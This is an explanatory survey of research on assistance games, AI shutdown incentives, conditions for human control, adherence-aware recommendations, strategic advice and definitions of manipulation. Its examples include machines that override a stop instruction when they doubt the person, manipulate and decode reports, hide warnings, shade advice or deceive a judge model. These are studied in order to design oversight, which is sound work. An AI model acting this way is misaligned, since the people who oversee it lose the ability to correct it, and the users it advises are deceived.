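Knowing θ more precisely lets the machine choose better actions, so it has a reason to watch and ask questions without any separate reward for curiosity. The person also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is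 above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A person who makes one of each gets 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

The optimal pair of policies is the best the person and the machine could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real machine must also cope with uncertainty about the person's strategy.

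### How the machine reads the person

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which a person and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The target is either a shape that needs both new blocks at the side or a mixed shape that needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

A *literal* robot assumes the person acts as if building alone, choosing at random among the correct moves. Someone who wants the side shape must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the mixed shape can start with either move. If the robot's initial probability for the side shape is 0.2, seeing a block at the side raises it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The mixed shape still looks more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a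 block at the side. Either way the result is the mixed shape, so someone who wants the side shape cannot get it. The same happens whenever the initial probability is below one third, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would react. Someone who wants the mixed shape would then start on top, because that move leaves no doubt. If the person starts at the side, the robot infers that they want the side shape. In both cases, it builds the shape the person wants.

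Earlier critics worried that pragmatic robots depend more heavily on their assumptions about people. The example supports them. If 20% of people want the side shape, the average rewards are:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person chooses moves that inform the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who aren't trying to teach it, because it treats their random moves as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate, which gives people more control over the result. That is true here for anyone who learns how the robot interprets their actions, but people who never learn get worse results.

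The paper also proves that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game exactly if every goal has a move that signals it unambiguously and signalling does not lower the person's payoff. Computation time then grows only in proportion to the numbers of goals and moves. The paperclip game does not meet the second condition, because the informative choice lowers the person's payoff by 0.04.

### Errors in the inferred goal

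People don't always choose the best option, so many inference methods assume that they choose better options more often. The usual formula, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. If someone chooses restaurant A over restaurant B 73% of the time, then β times the difference in value is about 1. If the designers set β to 1, A is better by 1. If they set it to 0.1, A is better by 10, and an assistant weighing the food against a longer drive would treat A as worth ten times as much extra driving.

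A wrong assumption can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the booking app lists A first, and this position alone adds 2 to β's product with the difference in value. If β is 1 and the person chooses A 73% of the time, they prefer B by 1 and usually take A out of habit. Watching more of the same choices would not help, because all three explanations predict that the person will keep choosing A 73% of the time. The assistant would need a different kind of evidence, such as what the person picks when B is listed first.

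In the earlier treatment example, a wrong assumption about adherence eventually shows up when patients do worse than forecast. An error in the inferred goal is harder to notice because the assistant measures its results against that goal.

### The off switch

A machine that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a person if it suits them and −8 if it doesn't, and the machine's probability that it suits them is 0.6. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 2.8. If the machine instead waits for a person who knows the answer and will stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reports that the group behind the assistance game proved a general result in 2017. If the person gives optimal instructions, the machine has an incentive to follow them, even without a rule requiring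 obedience.

The incentive weakens when people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong instruction a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 9.2e, which is less than 2.8 once e exceeds about 0.35. Above that rate, carrying on also has a higher expected value than obeying for a machine that has already been told to stop. Carrying on can be the right decision, since obeying someone who is wrong that often may leave them worse off. But the machine decides using its own estimate of the person's error rate.

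A wrong prior is more dangerous. If the machine assigns a probability of 0.99 to the plan suiting the person, it will ignore anyone whose error rate it estimates to be above 0.8%. If that confidence is misplaced, the machine will dismiss the instruction that could have corrected it. Carey and Everitt cite both failures from earlier work and conclude that the second undermines people's ability to correct important errors in these systems.

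### Distorting a report and decoding it

Carey and Everitt also construct a case in which a machine with exactly the same goal as a person manipulates them. The person is equally likely to want each of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Option 0 is to shut the machine down, which is always worth 0. Options 1 and 2 are each worth 1 if the person wants that option and −1 otherwise.

The machine can manipulate the person before they report what they want. The manipulation adds a bonus b to the person's utility if the machine then keeps running, much as flattery might be pleasant. It also moves their report up one number, with 2 wrapping round to 0. For a second kind of person, it moves the report up two numbers instead. Both kinds report accurately if the machine does not manipulate them.

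A machine that knows how the person's report shifts can correct for the distortion and choose what the person really wants. The person then gets 1 + b in two cases out of three and 0 in the third, for an average of (2/3)(1 + b). If the machine assumes the wrong kind of person, it always chooses an option the person doesn't want, and the average is −(2/3)(1 − b). Leaving the person alone and doing what they say yields an average of 2/3 for both kinds of person.

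| Bonus b | Manipulate and decode correctly | Manipulate and decode wrongly | Leave alone and obey | Confidence at which manipulation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | −0.60 | 0.67 | Above 95% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | Above 50% |

The paper's payoff formula includes a bonus of 1, but the −2/3 that Carey and Everitt report for a wrong decoding omits it. For any bonus between 0 and 1, a machine that is confident enough manipulates the person, and if it is mistaken, the person ends up worse off than if it had obeyed.

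This case combines both risks of optimizing against human reactions. The machine distorts what the person says to gain a real benefit, then relies on its response model to correct for the distortion. The honest policy doesn't need a model of how manipulation affects people, so an error in that model cannot make it perform worse.

### Conditions for keeping people in control

Carey and Everitt propose three conditions that would rule out the policy of distorting and decoding. *Obedience* means that the machine and any other programs it has set up always shut down when the person asks. The machine in the example violates this because it keeps running when someone who wants option 2 reports 0.

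A person is *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they can see, letting the machine continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down. They may also ask at other times. The machine must act so that the person remains vigilant. It could fail to do this by deceiving or threatening them.

*Caution* requires that shutting the machine down have an expected value of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome. Without this condition, a machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it took over a hospital's life support and left no backup, a vigilant person would have good reason not to switch it off.

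A machine that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the person. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, the person asks the machine to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is not harmful on average.

A machine could also benefit people by working out when they would want it to stop, regardless of what they say. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, infers what the user truly wants and does the opposite of the resulting instruction. This serves the user well until they start to care about being obeyed, and then they would be better off without the chatbot. The paper proves that a machine remains at least as good as shutdown after any change in the person's values that leaves them vigilant if, and only if, the machine is obedient and the person is vigilant to begin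 with.

These conditions concern shutdown, so they don't rule out other kinds of manipulation. The machine may influence a person's mood, their preferences or their instructions on other subjects, as long as it also does enough good that a vigilant person would let it continue. In Carey and Everitt's example, a machine cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The machine might also manipulate someone into being vigilant.

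Vigilance and caution are also hard to build in, because both definitions refer to the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could have the machine maximize it directly and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the person, or penalties for effects that are large or hard to reverse. They expect some existing methods to fall short, since the theorem requires the person to be vigilant with certainty.

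### Hiding information

An assistant that shares a person's goal can still have a reason to hide information from them. Suppose an assistant installs software updates, each worth 1 to the user if it is harmless and −5 if it is harmful. Some updates trigger a warning, and the user cancels whenever they see one. If the assistant estimates that only 10% of warnings are genuine, it expects an update with a warning to be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Cancelling the update would lose that value, so by the user's own values the assistant should hide the warning.

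Telling the user that nine warnings in ten are false would also solve the problem and leave the decision with them. Hiding the warnings looks better only if the explanation takes too much of the user's time or the response model predicts that they will cancel anyway. If 30% of warnings are actually genuine, an update with a warning is worth −0.8, and the user was right to cancel.

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious machine that keeps people vigilant cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their definition of vigilance seems to guarantee less, because it depends on what the person can see. Suppose 5% of updates trigger warnings, 30% of those updates are harmful, and all other updates are safe. If the machine hides the warnings, every update looks the same to the user and has a positive average value of 0.91. The user then has no reason to cancel any update and counts as vigilant,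 although an informed user would have cancelled the 5% that trigger warnings and been better off.

### Solving larger games

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, most with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together from a blueprint that only the person can see. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

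A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no credit for the person's work might stop the person from working in order to do it all itself.

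AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward is still to come. The program uses these estimates to simulate many sequences of moves by the person and the assistant, then picks the action that does best across them. It therefore plans with an explicit model of how the person will respond. With a simulated builder, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the builder's own block changes from 200 to 158.

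Training required a simulated person, and the team compared eight. Two were reinforcement learning programs that built houses as efficiently as they could. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and predicted real people's next actions poorly. Programs that imitated recordings of five people predicted single actions far better, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them finished only 17% to 18% in that time. Combining imitation with planning produced builders that worked at about the human pace and still predicted actions well.

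The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst, and those trained with the combination of imitation and planning did best. This is direct evidence that assuming users are rational can make an assistant less helpful, although the users in this comparison were simulated.

AssistanceZero, the best design, also worked with real people. Sixteen participants each built one house several times, alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper scored 1.7, and an expert human helper scored 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other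 wrong ones itself.

The game favours the theory in one important way, because the blueprint states exactly what the person wants. The software can therefore compute the true reward during training, and an assistant gains nothing by merely looking helpful. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for chatbots in which one language model plays the user and another judges whether the task was done. Deceiving the simulated user would not earn a reward if the judge noticed, but an assistant could still earn one by deceiving the judge.

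AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the person has some preference and acts on it, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both see the reward. The aim is to learn what each of the person's actions should mean and how the assistant should respond to it. Even with only ten preferences, and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 10^20 pairs of policies to consider.

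Their algorithms run efficiently and approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes widely believed to differ are equal. Halving the average shortfall from 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or only about four times as many if the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code the person can use to signal a change of plan.

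These guarantees hold only if the person also follows a specified algorithm, which is demanding. In each round, the algorithm computes a joint plan from all the person's past preferences, and the person carries out their part. The assistant must see the true reward, but real assistants usually see only clicks or ratings. The main results allow preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's earlier actions.

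### Whether there is a utility function to infer

All of this work assumes that some θ describes what the person wants. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this assumption is a substantive claim about values presented as a modelling choice, and that it is false. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks any two outcomes. If Berlin was right, some pairs have no correct ranking, and better data will not reveal one.

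The usual technical reply is to keep several objectives separate. The system discards any option that is worse than another on some objective and better on none, and leaves the remaining options unranked. Spizzirri accepts that this represents values better but answers that the system must still pick one of the remaining options. It has to do so by a hidden weighting, arbitrarily, or by asking a person each time, which is impractical at scale.

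This answer shows that someone must choose, as a doctor or a judge must, but not that every choice is a mistake. The objection is more serious for the way assistance games interpret behaviour. Suppose someone torn between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent leans each way equally often. Under Boltzmann rationality, an even split implies that the two options have the same value. A machine using that model would conclude that little is at stake and could make the choice itself, even though the person sees it as one of the most important decisions of their life.

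Spizzirri allows that a fixed objective is often adequate for a bounded task that people monitor from outside, such as building a house from a blueprint. An assistant that advises someone about their career or family would need a way to recognize when the person's hesitation means the choice should stay with them.

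## Theory of advice chosen for its expected effect

An assistant in an assistance game acts on the world directly, but many systems can only advise a doctor, judge or driver, who then decides what to do. The best recommendation depends on how that person will respond to it, as in the earlier treatment example.

### Advice that people sometimes ignore

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem with a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions and rewards like an assistance game but only one player. Later rewards count for less, by a factor λ per period. The person has a usual practice, π_base, and the system recommends a policy, π_alg. What actually happens is a mixture of the two:

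π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base,

where θ is adherence. The system should choose the π_alg that gives π_eff the highest expected return. This is no harder than an ordinary planning problem, because the designer can treat the person's habits as part of the environment. Recommending an action then means getting its consequences with probability θ and those of the habit otherwise.

The best advice can differ from the best action because advising the best action may lead people into situations they handle badly. One of the paper's examples can be retold as a medical case. A doctor can start a patient on a familiar drug or a new one. With either drug, the right follow-up leads to recovery, worth 1 in every later period, and the new drug also brings a one-time extra benefit of 0.1. The doctor usually prescribes the familiar drug and follows it up correctly, but their habitual follow-up to the new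 drug would cause permanent harm, worth −1 in every later period.

A system that assumes full adherence recommends the new drug with the right follow-up. If λ is 0.99, the expected returns are:

| Adherence θ | System recommends the new drug | Usual practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.11 | 98.01 |
| 0.99 | 96.17 | 98.01 |
| 0.9 | 80.46 | 98.01 |
| 0.5 | 49.05 | 98.01 |
| 0 | 98.01 | 98.01 |

A doctor who follows 99% of recommendations accepts the new drug and then reverts to the wrong follow-up in about 1% of cases. This lowers the return by 1.94 on average, while the new drug's extra benefit adds less than 0.1. Recommending the new drug improves the return only if adherence is above 99.95%. The return is lowest when adherence is about 50%, since a doctor who ignores all advice never prescribes the new drug. For any adherence strictly between 0% and 100%, the loss grows without limit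 as λ approaches 1. A mixture of the recommended and habitual policies can also do better than either policy alone, as in a variant of the example where the habitual follow-up to the new drug is better than the recommended one.

If the system chooses its advice for the actual level of adherence, the return is never below that of usual practice, and it never falls as adherence rises.

### When adherence can be ignored

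When each decision is independent of the others, as when unrelated patients arrive one after another, the best advice doesn't depend on how likely the person is to follow it. Recommending the best action gives the best result if the person follows the advice, and if they don't, they do what they would have done anyway. The earlier treatment example is an exception because abandoning the full treatment halfway is itself harmful.

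The argument also requires adherence to be the same for every recommendation. Suppose a person follows advice 30% of the time when it is worth 10 and 90% of the time when it is worth 8, and otherwise falls back on a habit worth 4. Recommending the better action yields 5.8 on average, and recommending the second best yields 7.6. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a case in Alibaba's warehouses, where researchers changed an order's recommended box size if workers would probably overrule the original one. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hepatitis C. It predicts each patient's adherence to each treatment option, because rules that assume perfect adherence may allocate treatments badly.

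A designer can also ignore adherence in any state where the person's usual practice is already optimal, or when adherence is high enough. In one simulation, an operator decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. If the operator normally never repairs it, advice that assumes full adherence is still best when adherence is at least 0.88, but below that it loses up to 13.34% of the achievable return. If the operator normally repairs the machine once it breaks, the loss is at most about 0.5% for any adherence above 0.35, and at most about 4% below that.

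Designers rarely know the exact level of adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that a lower bound on adherence is enough to get the best worst-case return. If adherence is between 0.6 and 0.9, the designer gets this return by planning for 0.6. This makes the response model much easier to specify, although the designer still has to know the person's usual practice.

A system can also learn how people respond while it advises them. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, count how often the person follows a recommendation and use the running average in a reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that the algorithm converges to the best recommendations if adherence stays fixed and the person's usual practice is known. Counting doesn't help when the advice matches that practice, because following the advice and ignoring it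 then look the same.

The algorithm in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) learns the average result of each recommendation from records of what people did after receiving it, rather than assuming that their habits are known. A designer who knows the highest rate at which people ignore advice can rule out some recommendations before looking at any records. Suppose losses range from 0 to 10 and people ignore at most 20% of recommendations. Recommending an action with a loss of 6 then leads to an average loss of at least 4.8, while recommending an action with a loss of 1 leads to an average loss of at most 2.8, so the designer can rule out the first. In a simulation of drivers following another car, the algorithm did better than advice chosen without accounting for compliance, but it assumes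 that people's responses to each recommendation don't change over time.

That assumption often fails in health apps. Pulick and Carpenter (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model patients whose capacity for treatment depends on both earlier recommendations and earlier adherence. Simple methods worked well enough for some types of patient. For others, planning around these effects left a shortfall in the worst cases that was a third to a half as large as the next-best method's.

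### Guarantees for any pattern of adherence

People often follow advice selectively. In Virginia, judges who saw the same high risk score were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants than Black defendants. A designer cannot observe such a pattern before deploying the system, so Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for advice that cannot make decisions less fair, whichever recommendations people follow.

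Unfairness here means the gap between two groups in how often deserving people get a favourable decision. Suppose a lender approves 70% of creditworthy applicants from group A and 50% from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. An algorithm that recommends approving 80% of both groups is fair on its own, but if the lender follows it only for group A, the approval rates become 80% and 50%, and the gap grows to 30 points. If the algorithm instead recommends approving 60% of both groups, the gap never grows, because it is 0, 10 or 20 points depending on which recommendations the lender follows.

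The paper's theorem generalizes this example. Advice is *compliance-robustly fair* if and only if it meets two conditions. Its gap must be no larger than the person's, and for every type of applicant, it must be at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group as the person is and no more favourable to the advantaged group.

This protection restricts what the system can recommend. If the lender underrates some creditworthy applicants in group A, correcting the mistake would improve accuracy, but robust advice cannot include the correction because the lender might follow only that part. If the lender's decisions are already perfectly fair, the only robust advice is to repeat them. Ge and colleagues also construct a case in which no advice is at once robust, fair on its own and at least as accurate as the person's decisions. They suggest that designers may do better not to require the algorithm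 to be fair on its own.

Researchers tested the idea on Virginia sentencing records by estimating how each of 170 judges would have decided without advice and when each would follow it. In the simulation, the risk tool Virginia used made nearly every judge less accurate and less fair. The most accurate algorithm made 54% of judges less fair. An algorithm that was fair on its own made 14% less fair and 27% less accurate. The robust algorithm improved accuracy and fairness for almost every judge and made only two slightly less fair. These figures assume that judges would treat new advice as they treated the old tool, though the theoretical guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption.

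The guarantee depends on knowing how people decide without advice. If each estimate can be off by 2 percentage points, the gap could grow by up to 8 percentage points. The theorem covers people who follow the advice, ignore it or settle somewhere between it and their own view, but not a judge who resents the tool and becomes harsher than before.

### Shading the advice

So far, the system has recommended the actions it is meant to get people to take. An adviser can also recommend something other than its target, expecting people to go only part of the way. Suppose a person's own guess is 0, the adviser's target for them is 10, and they will settle on the average of their guess and the advice. If the adviser says 10, the person ends up at 5, so the adviser says 20 to get them to 10.

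This works only if the adviser is right about how much weight the person gives to advice:

| Weight on the advice | Result if the adviser says 10 | Result if the adviser says 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |

Shaded advice brings people closer to the target than honest advice does if they give it a weight below two thirds, and leaves them further away if the weight is higher. Someone who fully trusts an adviser who shades ends up at 20, as far from the target as if they had ignored the advice. With honest advice, people end up closer to the target the more they trust the adviser.

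Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, add a second adviser. An employee might receive a recommendation from the company's software and then ask a chatbot for its opinion. In their model, the person gives a weight of 1 to their own guess μ, a weight of a to the adviser and, if they consult the second AI, a weight of b to its answer s. They then take the weighted average. The adviser can predict s, but knows only the probability p that the person will ask for it. To get as close as possible to a target r, measured by expected squared error, the adviser should say

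r + (r − μ)/a + Δ(r − s).

The middle term offsets the person's own guess. The last term pushes against the second AI, with a strength of

Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p),

where t = b/(1 + a) is the trust in the second AI relative to everything else. In the example, μ is 0, r is 10 and a is 1. If the second AI says 4, the results are:

| Chance that the person consults the second AI | Weight b on its answer | Best advice | Result without it | Result with it |
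|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 10 | – |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 26 | – | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 5.4 |

If the person always asks a second AI and the adviser can predict its answer, the second opinion does not stop the steering, because the adviser says 26 and still gets exactly 10. The adviser has less control when it doesn't know whether the person will ask, because it must choose one recommendation for both cases. In this example, the expected error is largest when the chance of consulting the second AI is 60%. The error also grows as the person trusts the second AI more and as that AI's answer becomes harder for the adviser to predict. It disappears if the two advisers agree.

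Uncertainty makes steering less precise but doesn't prevent it. With equal weights, the adviser still moves the person from 0 to around 9 or 11. A second opinion offers real protection only when the person gives it much more weight than the first, as in the last row.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants. When participants saw two AI recommendations, their final forecasts weighted their own first guess at about 0.35, the company's AI at 0.37 and the personal AI at 0.28. In some later rounds, the company's AI exactly offset the personal AI's error, on the assumption that people would average the two recommendations and ignore their own guess. The average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 in comparable rounds without the adjustment. The difference was too uncertain to show that the adjustment helped.

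The game also made people type a code before consulting the personal AI, to test whether they would take the trouble. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 participants never got its advice, 12 got it once and 29 got it both times. If everyone had been equally likely to get it, the numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. People's consistency from round to round weakens the limit on steering, because an adviser that learns which people usually consult a second AI faces little uncertainty about any one of them and can tailor its advice almost exactly.

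### Persuasion without false statements

Shading advice works only while people don't know about it. Someone who learns that an adviser doubles its numbers can halve them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a form of influence that works even on a fully rational person who knows exactly what the adviser is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge would always acquit. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the full results.

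A perfectly reliable investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation points to the guilt of all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts them all. This raises the conviction rate to 60% without anyone making a false statement.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. It leads to the correct verdict in 70 of 100 cases, the same as acquitting everyone, whereas a reliable investigation would have led to the correct verdict in all 100. The only constraint on a rational judge's beliefs is that they average out to the initial 30%, which they do because 60% of cases end with a belief of 50% and the rest with a belief of 0%. The prosecutor chooses how to spread those beliefs. Raising the judge's belief to exactly 50% is enough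 for a conviction, and lowering it to zero in other cases does the prosecutor no harm because the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

The best design is fragile because it leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever the judge convicts. If 29% of defendants are guilty instead of 30%, the same finding implies a 49% probability of guilt, and a judge who knows this acquits everyone, so the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. The same happens if the judge requires 51% certainty. A prosecutor can leave a safety margin by designing the investigation for a judge who requires 60%. This lowers the conviction rate to 50% but works for any judge who requires 60% or less. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. For problems with two possible states, such as guilt and innocence,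 it identifies the priors that are worst for the prosecutor and the best signals to use.

The theory assumes that the adviser cannot hide or alter the result, and that the other person knows how the adviser gathered the evidence. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's report is genuine only with some probability. Otherwise it contains whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the firm reading it cannot tell the difference. If the prosecutor could replace the result with a finding of guilt 10% of the time, that finding would imply a 47% probability of guilt, and a judge who knew this would acquit. The prosecutor could restore the 60% conviction rate by making the genuine investigation slightly stricter.

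The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows how the investigation was designed and discounts its findings accordingly, so on average he never does worse than he would without it. People who use an AI adviser rarely know how it chooses which facts to show them, so they cannot make the same correction. If they take a biased selection of true facts for a fair one, they can do worse on average than they would with no advice.

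### Changing how a person decides

An adviser can also influence how a person weighs the options. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) consider goals that require long effort with little immediate reward, such as recovering from a shoulder injury through physical therapy. They model the patient as someone who plans perfectly but with unhelpful parameters. The patient may give too little weight to future rewards, represented by a low discount factor γ, or may find the exercises too unpleasant. An AI system can temporarily raise γ, for instance by asking the patient to imagine the future vividly, or make the exercises feel less unpleasant, for instance by awarding badges.

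Suppose recovery is worth 10, each exercise session costs 1, every session brings the patient one step closer, and giving up is worth 0. With k steps left, continuing is worth

10γᵏ − (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

A patient with a γ of 0.5 continues only with one or two steps left, because continuing with three left is worth −0.5. If the system raises γ to 0.8, continuing is worth 2.7 with three steps left and 1.1 with four, but still slightly less than zero with five. The system should therefore do nothing while the patient is five or more steps away, intervene at three or four, and stop intervening at two. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model always has this form, although any of the three stages may be empty. If interventions are costly, the system waits until the patient is closer to the goal.

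The simple model lets the system adapt to a new person within a few attempts, but the advantage depends on how well the model fits that person. Nofshin and colleagues tested it on simulated people who broke its assumptions. With small departures, it beat every alternative in 9 of 12 tests. When people chose their actions somewhat randomly, its average score was −7.2, against −16.0 for the best alternative. With much more randomness, the advantage disappeared (−24.3 against −23.4). When the model badly misjudged how close the person was to the goal, it did clearly worse than the best alternative. The model also leaves out *habituation*, the tendency of repeated prompts to lose their effect.

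Raising γ also changes the standard by which the patient judges the plan. With three steps left, the patient would prefer to give up under the original γ but to continue under the higher one, so their preference doesn't settle whether the intervention helped them. Nofshin and colleagues use the patient's stated goal as the standard. They warn that the system must not manipulate people, that designers should use it only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that it must not change that goal. The algorithm doesn't enforce these limits, so a designer could use it to promote a purchase that the person had never wanted.

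## Proposed tests for manipulation

To keep a system from manipulating people, designers need a test that separates manipulation from legitimate influence. Researchers have proposed many, but these tests give different results even in simple cases.

Suppose a health app has recommended the full treatment from the earlier example, which is worth 10 to a patient who finishes it and −10 to one who stops halfway. Of every 100 patients who finish, 2 relapse, compared with 10 of every 100 who stop. The second half of the treatment also causes unpleasant side effects in 30 of every 100 patients. The app can stay silent or show one of three warnings, with these illustrative effects:

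| Warning | What it tells the patient | Adherence | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.60 | 2 |
| True | Both relapse rates and the chance of side effects | 0.75 | 5 |
| Selective | Stopping makes a relapse five times as likely | 0.85 | 7 |
| Exaggerated | Half of those who stop relapse | 0.95 | 9 |

An app that maximizes expected value shows the exaggerated warning. A good test should rule out that choice but still allow the true warning, which also raises adherence.

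### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decisions.

Under the definition, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it gets people to stop and think. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

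Under this test, deception is a form of hidden influence, so the exaggerated warning counts as manipulation and the true warning does not. The selective warning probably also counts, because a patient who reads "five times as likely" cannot tell that the risk is only 10%, or that the app has left out the side effects.

This definition has more trouble with open pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, although the target can hardly fail to notice them. An app that told patients every hour that they were letting their families down would be applying open pressure. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide an influence, and that people who notice an influence can allow for it. This reply doesn't fit a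 teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager never tries to hide the purpose and may still get the phone.

Designers must also decide what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that alerts users to manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user doesn't know about. Patients know that the health app is meant to get them through treatment, so this definition would not count even the invented statistic as manipulation. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that few people understand how AI systems work, so much of what these systems do may already be covert. Surveys are an unreliable check because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

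### Bypassing or subverting reason

Many philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine. It doesn't fit an exaggerated warning, because a patient who continues treatment because they believe that half of those who stop will relapse is reasoning well from a false premise.

A looser version of the test counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, but the pictures aren't obviously manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview isn't obviously manipulative either, although one good outfit is little evidence of what someone is like at work.

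In more recent accounts, manipulation subverts reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's view that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons for acting, often by using that person's ability to reason. This view covers both the exaggerated and the selective warnings, but it doesn't settle whether the reasons that matter are the ones the patient currently recognizes or the ones the facts give them.

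According to a closely related account, manipulation is trickery that puts someone in a faulty mental state. The fault may be a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to the situation, or attention fixed on something less important. This accounts well for the selective warning, which misdirects the patient's attention even though everything in it is true. Like the hidden influence account, it has trouble accounting for nagging and peer pressure. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation but rejects it.

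Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether the mental state a manipulator induces must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. A program with no opinion about what is true cannot try to spread what it considers false, so only the first version clearly applies to it.

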